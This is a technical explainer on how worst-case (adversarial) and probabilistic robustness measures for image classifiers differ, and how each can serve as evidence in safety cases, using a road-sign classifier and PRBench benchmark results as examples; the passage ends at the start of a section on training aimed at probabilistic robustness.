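# Worst-case and probabilistic robustness measures in assurance claims

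## What are an assurance claim and a robustness measure?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system's safety or security holds. Engineers write such cases for nuclear plants, military equipment and medical devices, and have begun to write them for systems that contain machine learning. For those systems, the evidence can include a robustness measure, which is a figure for how well a trained model keeps giving the right answer when something alters its input. Worst-case measures concern whether any alteration within a stated limit makes the model fail, while probabilistic measures concern how often it fails when the alterations are random. Both are called "robustness" and both are often given as percentages, so it is easy to use one in an argument that requires the other.

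Regulators of driverless vehicles now ask for this kind of argument. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must demonstrate that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as following a safety-case approach. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety.

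One component of such a vehicle is a classifier that reads road signs. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. This one takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its input is 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. It computes a score for every label on its list ("stop", "speed limit 50" and so on) and outputs the label with the highest score. Electronic noise from the camera's sensor and streaks of rain can alter the image without anyone intending it, but a person can also deliberately change the sign.

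### Claim, argument and evidence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), a claim is a statement, usually in ordinary language, about some property of the system, its design or its environment. Evidence means observations, measurements or experiments. The argument connects the two in steps. Each step justifies a broader claim from narrower ones, down to claims that evidence can support directly, and includes a written explanation of why the broader claim follows. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), uses the same concepts. The series' part on assurance cases, also titled *Systems and software engineering*, adds context, meaning the scope and assumptions that bound a claim.

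Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two steps by which evidence typically enters an argument. The first establishes a claim about "something measured", and the second connects it to a claim about "something useful". Suppose engineers show the sign classifier 10,000 stop-sign images with simulated rain, and they measure 12 misreadings. The useful claim might be that the classifier will misread fewer than one stop sign in 500 on the wet roads of a particular city. Connecting the two requires an argument that the simulated rain resembles real rain, that the images resemble that city's signs, and that 10,000 images are enough. A robustness measure is always something measured, and it may be correct and still give no support to the useful claim.

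The most demanding claims need an argument because testing alone would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. That life is between 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>9</sup> flights of about 90 minutes each, so the requirement is no more than about one critical failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Yet if a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will survive the same number again is only about 50%. Supporting the aircraft figure by testing alone would therefore take about 10<sup>9</sup> hours, or some 115,000 years. Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults can infer from a failure-free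 test that a further failure-free period ten times as long is likely. Much of the argument is there to justify that prior confidence.

### What a numerical claim has to contain

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, observe that a top claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. Their remedy is a step that replaces the vague claim with a more precise one, for instance that the probability of failure on demand is less than some number X. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. For the classifier, each sign that comes into view is one.)

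A precise claim needs a defined quantity, a threshold and stated conditions. If any of these is missing, two honest people can disagree about whether a vehicle passes. The European Union's rules for automated vehicles provide an example with all three. In a footnote to its original text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative criterion of 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation, which specifies what to count, what to divide it by and the threshold. The criterion applies to transport services and situations comparable with those that supplied the accident data, within the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.

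By that standard, "our sign classifier is 99% robust" is too vague to be much of a claim. It could mean that an attacker failed to fool the classifier on 99 of every 100 test images, or that 99% of random disturbances left its answer unchanged. It also doesn't specify how large the disturbances were, or who or what produced them.

### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a change to an input. For the sign classifier, it is a list of 3,072 small numbers, one to add to each number in the image. Specifying which perturbations a claim covers requires a measure of their size, and researchers mostly use a mathematical norm. The L<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single number. The L<sub>2</sub> norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, with each of the 3,072 numbers treated as a coordinate. The same perturbation can have very different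 sizes under the two norms. If every number shifts by 0.03, the L<sub>∞</sub> size is 0.03, but the L<sub>2</sub> size is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66.

The perturbation set is the collection of all the changes to an input that a claim allows for. In the notation of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, for an original image x it contains every image x′ that satisfies

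$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen distance and $\epsilon$ the limit on it. (Strictly, this is the set of altered images, which comes to the same thing.) An adversarial example is an image in that set on which the classifier gives a wrong answer. An attack that produces one is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular label, say "speed limit 50" in place of "stop".

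Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. They designed the perturbations to work under varying physical conditions. The usual perturbation sets can miss such attacks. A white sticker on a red sign changes a few of the 3,072 numbers by a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged, so it falls far outside an L<sub>∞</sub> limit of 0.03. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2019 that the neighbourhoods in use were arbitrary and that norms of this kind poorly represent what people see. They also pointed out that someone who wants to defeat a sign reader can just cover the sign. Norm-based sets are still useful because they allow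 exact statements and comparisons between models, but the choice of set needs to be justified in the assurance case like any other modelling assumption.

### How an attack algorithm searches

An attack algorithm searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example. There are 3,072 numbers to adjust, so it can't try every possibility. Many attacks use the loss, a number that is large when the classifier's scores fit the correct label badly. The loss guides changes to the model during training, but an attacker keeps the model fixed and uses the loss to guide changes to the image.

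Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard example. The algorithm starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change the image's 3,072 numbers to raise the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction. If the step moves the image outside the perturbation set, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest allowed point. It then repeats the process. If the label changes at any step, the algorithm has found an adversarial example. A targeted version instead lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

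Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. Attackers who can only submit images and see the model's answers have other methods, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, create adversarial images against it, and try them on the real model, which works surprisingly often.

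A failed search for an adversarial example is weak evidence of robustness, because the algorithm may have missed one that exists. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that appeared robust against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one.

The same search can improve a model. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples found during training, each with its correct label. Zhang and colleagues write the aim as

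$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} f(x', y; \theta)\right],$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, (x, y) for a training image and its correct label, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for the perturbation set around x, and f for the loss. The inner part looks for the allowed image on which the model does worst. The outer part then adjusts the model so that its average loss on those worst images falls. In practice an algorithm such as PGD stands in for the exact maximum, so the training protects against what the search happened to find. It also costs computing time and, usually, some accuracy on unaltered images.

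### Threat models and operational profiles

An attack makes sense only relative to a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In the road sign example, the attacker might want the classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit. They might have a copy of the classifier, a printer and one evening, and be able to put stickers on the sign but not touch the vehicle's computer. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but testers use them to see how the system performs against the worst adversary.

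Real attackers may use much cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite an investigation in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation. A threat model that admits only tiny, mathematically optimised perturbations would exclude all of these attacks.

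An operational profile describes disturbances that nobody intends, such as rain. It is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. For the vehicle, it covers how often each kind of sign appears, at what distance, in what light and weather, and with how much sensor noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, traces the concept to software reliability engineering and argues that the random disturbances in a robustness test should reflect the profile. The profile differs from the operational design domain of the European rules, which lists the conditions a driving system is built for but not how often each occurs.

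Those frequencies can change a result substantially. Suppose the classifier misreads 2% of stop signs in heavy rain and 0.01% in dry weather. In a town where 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, it misreads about 0.11% of stop signs overall. In a town where 30% do, the same classifier misreads about 0.61%, more than five times the rate.

### Reliability, safety and security

An assurance case has to separate reliability, safety, and security, which overlap in everyday speech. Reliability concerns failures in ordinary use, safety concerns failures that cause harm, and security concerns failures that someone causes deliberately.

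A misread stop sign is a reliability failure even if it causes no harm, as when the vehicle brakes anyway because its map also records the sign. A safety claim about the vehicle therefore needs more than a figure for the classifier, and Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. As a hypothetical example, if the vehicle meets ten stop signs an hour and one misreading in 1,000 ends in a death, a misreading probability of one in 100,000 per sign would by itself use up the Commission's indicative allowance of 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour. Such misreadings can happen in a system that has no fault, and the Commission's definition of operational safety covers fault-free hazards, including those from fog, rain and missed detections.

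Security work deals with deliberate attacks. Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude plain inaccuracy from their survey, because it causes failures without an adversary. Safety work has to cover attacks as well as accidents. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues hold that systems are not safe if they are not secure. A collision at a junction is just as bad whether an attacker's stickers or rain caused it. A safety case for the vehicle therefore has to address both kinds of cause, though a single number is unlikely to measure both.

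For a single image of a stop sign, the worst-case question is whether any allowed change to the image makes the classifier misread it. The probabilistic question is how likely the classifier is to misread the image when noise and rain change it at random. Zhao links the worst-case question to malicious settings and security, and the probabilistic one to reliability and safety, where it can be enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level rather than at zero. The answers can differ greatly. If just one of the patterns that the 3,072 numbers allow causes a misreading, the classifier fails in the worst case, but that pattern may add almost nothing to the probability of a misreading.

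## How do worst-case and probabilistic robustness differ in definition?

Probabilistic measures need a probability distribution over perturbations, which worst-case measures don't use. Most other differences between the two families follow from this.

In the formulas below, x is an image, y is its correct label, and f(x) is the label the classifier outputs. A perturbation δ has size ‖δ‖ under the chosen norm, and γ is the largest size the claim allows. In the earlier adversarial-training formula, f stood for the loss, which is written as ℓ from here on.

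### One image, worst case

Zhao separates three worst-case questions about a single input. The simplest is whether an adversarial example exists, that is, whether there is any δ with

$$\|\delta\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The answer is yes or no. A more informative question is how large a perturbation the classifier can always withstand:

$$r(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \ne y\}.$$

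Here inf (infimum) means the greatest lower bound, so r(x) is the distance from the image to the nearest error. If γ is less than r(x), there is no adversarial example within distance γ of the image, and if γ is greater, there is one. If γ equals r(x), knowing r(x) doesn't settle whether there is one. For a large network, r(x) is usually too hard to compute exactly, so evaluators find upper and lower bounds instead. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.8 shows that r(x) is at most 0.8, and a certified radius of 0.2 proves that r(x) is at least 0.2.

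The remaining question is how high the loss can go:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta),$$

with θ as before. If ℓ is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 exactly when an adversarial example exists. Attacks need a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. With three or more labels, the highest cross-entropy and the existence of an error can come apart. Suppose one perturbed stop sign gets probabilities of 0.40 for "stop" and 0.30 for each of two other labels. The classifier still answers "stop", with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbed copy gets 0.45 for "stop" and 0.55 for "speed limit 50", which is an error with a loss of only 0.80. An algorithm that returned just the highest-loss image would miss it.

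### One image, probabilistic

The probabilistic robustness of an image, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for their benchmark of training methods, is

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim \Pr(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,I\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\,\right].$$

Pr(·|x) is the distribution of perturbations around x. The indicator I is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over draws. PR is the long-run share of independent draws that the classifier labels correctly.

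An earlier version is more general. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, compute the probability of a violation,

$$\mathcal{I}[p,s] = \int \mathbb{1}\{s(x')\ge 0\}\,p(x')\,dx',$$

where p is the distribution of the inputs x′ and s is a function that reaches zero or more when the network breaks a stated property. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. But the property can also be something else, and one of their examples is a network that gives an unmanned aircraft steering advice, where a violation leads to a collision.

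Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, connect worst-case and probabilistic robustness. If the noise stays inside the perturbation set, testing for worst-case failure amounts to checking whether PR is below 1. An image with 99% of its neighbourhood classified correctly and an image with 1% both fail that test, although random noise would rarely cause an error on the first and nearly always would on the second. The equivalence does not hold for Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit on its size, so PR falls below 1 if the classifier errs on any region of positive volume, however far from x.

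Papers also differ in what they count as a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, list three common definitions of an adversarial example: the model's label for the perturbed image differs from its label for the original, from the original's correct label, or from the perturbed image's correct label. Zhao's formula for PR uses the model's own label for the original, f(x), where *PRBench* uses the correct label, y. If a classifier reads a stop sign as "speed limit 50" both unperturbed and under every perturbation, it scores 1 on that image by Zhao's formula and 0 by *PRBench*'s. An assurance claim about correct readings therefore needs the version with y.

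### From one image to a whole model

Robust accuracy extends the yes-or-no question to a test set. Let x′ᵢ be the image that an attack produces from test image xᵢ, and N the number of test images. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\{f(x'_i)=y_i\}.$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this figure to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen image lies further than γ from the nearest error. Since attacks can miss errors, the measured share can overstate the true share for the test set but not understate it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead averages, over inputs, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label. That average hides inputs whose labels change under very small perturbations. For example, two images at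 distances of 0.01 and 1.99 have the same mean as two images at 1.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case within each image's perturbation set but averages across images, so it depends on the choice of test images. Extending the worst case to all images gives what Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call global robustness, which requires any two inputs within the allowed distance γ of each other to get the same label. They consider this too strong to be practical. No useful image classifier can satisfy it, because a photograph of a stop sign can be blended into one of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than γ. Each step would have to keep the previous step's label, so both photographs would get the same label.

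On the probabilistic side, the obvious summary is the average of PR(xᵢ, γ) over the test images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a different one, the share of images whose PR reaches a required level:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I\{PR(x_i,\gamma)\ge 1-\rho\}.$$

The tolerance ρ is the highest failure probability that the evaluator will accept on each image, and the choice of ρ can change which classifier ranks higher on ProbAcc. Suppose classifier A has a PR of 0.98 on every image, while classifier B has a PR of 1 on 98% of images and 0 on the other 2%. Both have an average PR of 0.98. With ρ = 0.05, A scores 100% on ProbAcc and B scores 98%. With ρ = 0.01, A drops to 0% and B stays at 98%.

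The denominator can differ too. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compute average PR and ProbAcc only over images that the model classifies correctly before any noise is added, but they compute robust accuracy over all test images. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and 855 of those meet the tolerance, its ProbAcc is 95% by this convention and 85.5% over the whole test set. As Zhang and colleagues read it, Robey and colleagues' code kept the misclassified images in the denominator.

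Total statistical robustness replaces the test set with a distribution of inputs. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p_{\mathcal{D}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim p(\cdot\mid X)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(X')\ne Y\}\right]\right].$$

The outer average runs over images X and correct labels Y from the data distribution p_𝒟, and the inner average runs over perturbed versions X′ of each image. Despite its name, this is an error rate, so lower is better, whereas Zhao's version counts unchanged labels, so higher is better. For a reliability claim, the outer distribution should be the operational profile. Wang and colleagues also define a statistically robust risk, which replaces the count of errors with a loss, so that reading "stop" as "speed limit 50" can be assigned a larger loss than reading it as "give way".

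They illustrate how probabilistic robustness differs from robust accuracy with a network that diagnoses disease from noisy medical scans. Training for the worst case might make the network immune to every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but often wrong under random noise on the other 20%. A network that is right on 95% of random perturbations overall would be preferable here, even if it were fully immune on far fewer scans. The argument assumes that nobody is tampering with the scans.

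Mangal and colleagues propose another whole-model property, which Zhao calls probabilistic Lipschitzness:

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\left(\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\middle|\; \|x'-x\|\le\gamma\right)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here g(x) is the model's list of output probabilities, not its label, and D is the distribution of real inputs. For two inputs drawn from D that lie within γ of each other, the outputs must differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε. Mangal and colleagues intend this definition for settings without an adversary. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model that gives every image the same output always passes. Passing also doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs get the same label. With k = 2, two images at a distance of 0.1 can have outputs 0.2 apart, which is enough to change the probabilities of two classes from 0.55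 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55.

| Measure | What the number is | What a report has to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Share of test images that survive an attack | Norm, γ, attack, test set |
| Average PR | Mean probability of a right answer | Noise distribution, γ, test set, treatment of images misread without noise |
| ProbAcc(ρ) | Share of images with PR of at least 1 − ρ | As for average PR, and ρ |
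| Total statistical robustness | Overall probability of an error (or of no change) under noise | Noise distribution, γ if the noise has a limit, input distribution, reference label |
| Probabilistic Lipschitzness | Pass or fail | Norms, input distribution, γ, k, ε |

The noise distribution and radius can matter more than the choice of model. In *PRBench*, one ordinarily trained image classifier has an average probabilistic robustness of 97.6% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, 47.1% under uniform noise of radius 0.12, and 30.6% under Gaussian noise of radius 0.12.

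### Measures between the average and the worst case

The average loss over perturbations can be low even when a few perturbations cause very high losses, while the maximum depends on a single perturbation. Several measures from finance fall between the two because they are based on the worst share of perturbations, ρ. For example, suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations, with a loss of 0.1 on 96 of them, 1 on three and 9 on one. The mean loss is 0.216 and the worst-case loss is 9. If ρ is 5%, the worst share consists of the five perturbations with the highest losses.

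The ρ-essential supremum, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. In the notation of Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, with their p written as ρ, it is

$$\rho\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}\,\ell = \inf\{t : \Pr[\ell > t]\le\rho\}.$$

In the example it is 0.1, because only 4% of the perturbations have a higher loss. It would still be 0.1 if the largest loss were 9,000.

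Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share ρ. In the example, that is the mean of 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, or 2.42. Robey and colleagues use it for training because it has a form that is easy to minimise:

$$\text{CVaR} = \inf_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)]}{\rho}\right\}.$$

The number α is a trial threshold, and only losses above it add to the second term. CVaR notation varies between papers. Robey and colleagues write the mean over the worst 5% as CVaR with the subscript 0.95, while Bungert and colleagues use the tail share itself, here 0.05, as the subscript. A report should therefore state which share it means.

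Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) uses the whole distribution but weights large losses exponentially:

$$\text{EVaR} = \inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]}{\rho}.$$

It is never below CVaR, and in the example it is about 6.9. Some training methods use a related expression with a fixed t and no ρ. Robey and colleagues object that a given t has no clear relationship to a level of robustness.

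With the 0–1 loss, two of these measures depend only on the failure probability q = 1 − PR. The ρ-essential supremum is 1 if q exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over all test images is 1 − ProbAcc(ρ). CVaR is q/ρ, capped at 1. At ρ = 0.01, an image with q = 0.001 has an essential supremum of 0 but a CVaR of 0.1.

As ρ shrinks towards zero, all three measures rise towards the essential supremum, the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability zero. In the example this is 9, the true worst case. In general the essential supremum can be lower than the true worst case, because an event of probability zero can still be possible. Bungert and colleagues construct a classifier for two data points that is right everywhere around one of them but wrong at the point itself. Random noise has no chance of landing on exactly that point, so the limiting probabilistic risk is 0. They fix this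 by counting a data point as a failure if the classifier misclassifies it or if its failure probability under noise exceeds ρ, which raises the risk in their example to 1/2.

An isolated error of this kind can't occur in a network whose scores vary continuously with the input. If a wrong label has strictly the highest score at some image, it also does so in a small region around it, and noise that covers the whole perturbation set has some chance of landing there. That chance may be far smaller than any ρ an evaluator can test. Bungert and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions and with no restriction on the type of classifier, the lowest achievable probabilistic risk tends to the lowest achievable adversarial risk as ρ shrinks. This result concerns the best possible classifiers, so it doesn't show that the two risks are close for the particular classifier in a vehicle.

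### A linear example

The gap is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two labels, because its decision boundary, the set of images on which the two labels tie, is flat. Suppose the image has 3,072 numbers, as the sign classifier's does, and lies at an L<sub>2</sub> distance d = 0.5 from the boundary. We add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to each number and ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on their values.

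In the worst case, a perturbation straight at the boundary reaches it at length 0.5, and any longer perturbation in that direction succeeds, so the safe radius r(x) is 0.5.

For the random case, only the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of coordinates, so the failure probability is

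$$q = \Phi(-d/\sigma) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9\times10^{-7},$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. That is about 3 in 10 million. Yet the noise is not small. Its typical length is σ√3,072, or about 5.5, eleven times the length of the attack.

The noise has so little effect because it rarely points at the boundary. Suppose the classifier gives all 3,072 numbers weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. The attack changes each number by only 0.009, but always in the direction that favours the wrong label, so the effects add up. The noise typically changes each number by about 0.1, more than ten times as much, but only about half of those changes favour the wrong label, and they are largely cancelled by the other half. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is usually within a degree or two of parallel to the boundary, while noise of length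 5.5 has to tilt towards the boundary by more than 5 degrees to cross it.

Ford and colleagues use a model's error rate under noise to calculate the distance to the nearest error. If a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise depends on the number of coordinates in the input. It is 0.17 with three coordinates, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error, and more than 20 times that distance with 3,072.

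With more than two labels there are several boundaries, and adding up the probabilities of crossing each one would double-count noise that crosses more than one. Han and colleagues give an exact formula for linear models that accounts for the angles between the boundaries by using the joint Gaussian distribution of the noise across all of them. For neural networks, whose boundaries are curved, the distance to the nearest error can be shorter or longer than the failure probability would suggest.

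In the two-label example, the image has an adversarial example at γ = 0.51 and none at γ = 0.49. It meets a tolerance of ρ = 10<sup>-6</sup> but not 10<sup>-7</sup>, and its CVaR for the 0–1 loss at ρ = 10<sup>-6</sup> is 0.29. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 raises the failure probability to about 6 in 1,000, roughly 20,000 times as high, but the safe radius stays at 0.5.

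## How differently do the two measures rate the same models?

In the linear example, one image had an adversarial example close by but almost no chance of an error under noise. Real networks show the same difference between the two measures across whole test sets. PRBench, the source of several definitions above, is the first benchmark built around probabilistic robustness (PR). Its current version, in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), scores 222 image classifiers on both kinds of measure.

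### How PRBench computes its scores

The classifiers cover seven datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs in 200 categories, and ten architectures, from a four-layer network with 1.1 million parameters to a transformer with 307 million. The paper reports 13 training methods, but the groups it lists add up to 12. One is ordinary training on unaltered images, and six are forms of adversarial training. Four others target PR by training with random noise. Three of these add a single random perturbation to each training image (uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise), and the fourth minimises CVaR, estimated from 20 random perturbations per image. The last method, AT-PR, adapts adversarial training to target PR.

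To measure robust accuracy, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with 10 and with 20 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is the strongest of the four. To measure PR, they drew 100 random perturbations per test image and counted the model's correct predictions. On colour images they used noise radii of 8/255 (about 0.03), 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. The models were trained with perturbations of up to 8/255, so the three larger radii test them beyond that range.

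A hundred draws give only a rough estimate of any one image's failure probability. An image with a true failure probability of 2% has a 40% chance of failing on at most one draw, which is few enough to pass ProbAcc at a tolerance of 1%. The average over 10,000 test images varies much less.

### One network, three kinds of training

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as the sign classifier's input. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 11.7 million parameters. The PR figures below are averages under uniform noise.

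| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Noise-augmented (uniform) | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

At radius 0.03, the PR scores for noise-augmented and adversarial training differ by only half a point, while robust accuracy differs by 46 points. The noise-augmented network meets the 1% tolerance on 94.9% of the images it classifies correctly, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero.

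Conversely, PR can vary widely among models with the same robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the largest transformer in the benchmark has a PR of 88.07% at radius 0.12 and ResNet-18 has 47.07%, but both have 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Why the columns cannot be subtracted

The PR of 99.63% and the robust accuracy of 46.34% have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap between random and worst-case failure. PR here excludes images that the model misclassifies without noise, while robust accuracy includes them. For the adversarially trained network, those are 16% of the test images. Of the images it classifies correctly without noise, it still classifies 55.3% correctly under AutoAttack (46.34 divided by 83.83).

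Computing PR over the whole test set can change the ranking of the training methods as well as the size of the gap. An image that the model misreads without noise then counts as a failure, so the figure is PR times clean accuracy. At radius 0.03 the ranking reverses, with 92.6% for ordinary training, 93.3% for noise-augmented training and 83.5% for adversarial training. At radius 0.12 adversarial training is ahead again, with 79.5% against 66.4% for noise-augmented training and 44.6% for ordinary training. For the large transformer, adversarial training is behind even at 0.12, with 85.6% against 89.1% for noise-augmented training.

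Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a model that keeps giving a wrong answer under noise isn't robust in any useful sense. They are right about that, but it is a reason to score such an image as zero rather than leave it out, and one of the papers they quote in support states that the robustness of a misclassified sample should be 0. A reliability claim about all the signs a vehicle meets has to account for stop signs that the classifier misreads even in clear weather. It therefore needs either to include those images in the denominator or to report clean accuracy alongside the PR.

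### What adversarial training improves, and what it costs

In the benchmark's figures, adversarial training improves both measures. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all six forms of adversarial training give a PR above 99% at radius 0.03 and above 93% at radius 0.12, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.8% and 49.1%. Zhang and colleagues say the gain in PR comes "for free" with training meant for the worst case.

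The gain extends to other kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise of radius 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise has a PR of 70.46%, while the PGD-trained network, which was never trained on random noise, has 91.54%. Laplace noise gives nearly the same result.

Training on noise barely improves worst-case robustness. A model trained with CVaR has a robust accuracy of 41.79% under 10-step PGD and 33.45% under 20-step PGD, but zero under both the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Testing it only with PGD would therefore have overstated its robustness.

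The linear example suggests why training against attacks also helps with noise, while training on noise helps much less against attacks. Moving the nearest error further away also makes noise less likely to reach an error. But random noise seldom points towards the nearest error, so a model can learn to handle nearly all of its training noise without learning anything about the few directions an attack would use.

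Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the drop is 11 points with PGD and 21 with adversarial logit pairing, a variant that also pushes the model's outputs on clean and adversarial images closer together. The drop can be larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Zhang and colleagues' *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* reports 74.61% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 54.50% for a PGD-trained one.

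PGD training also increases generalisation error, the score on training images minus the score on test images. The PGD-trained network has a gap of 25 points for robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. For PR at radius 0.03, its gap is 11.4 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training and 4.8 for noise-augmented training. These PR gaps must use a different denominator from the PR column, since adding 11.4 to 99.63 would give a training score above 100. They are consistent with the figures for the whole test set, where 83.5 plus 11.4 gives 94.9. Much of the gap may therefore be ordinary overfitting, in which the network classifies a larger share of its training images than its test images correctly, with or without noise.

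Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. It concerns how much the gradient used in training can change between two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_2)-\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_1)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| + \eta.$$

Here ℓ is the training loss, and β and η are constants. If η is zero, nearly identical models have nearly identical gradients. When ℓ is the loss at the worst perturbation, a tiny change in θ can move that perturbation to a different part of the perturbation set and make the gradient jump. This makes η positive, and η grows with the radius γ. Their upper bound on generalisation error grows with η, and they prove that CVaR training has no such term. These results are consistent with the measured gaps, but upper bounds don't establish the cause.

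From these results, Zhang and colleagues "cautiously" propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at PR. They add that adversarial training still has trouble balancing robustness, generalisation and clean accuracy. Their overall ranking also favours adversarial training, but it weights all the metrics equally, including robust accuracy, and they acknowledge that different applications would justify different weights. For a system that nobody has a reason to attack and whose noise stays small, the whole-test-set figures point towards noise augmentation. It took 3 seconds per pass through the training data, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 for PGD training.

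### Training aimed at the probability

Training for PR makes sense when the claim is about random disturbances, because concentrating on the single worst perturbation takes effort and reduces clean accuracy for something the claim doesn't cover. Two recent methods target PR while trying to keep the strengths of adversarial training.

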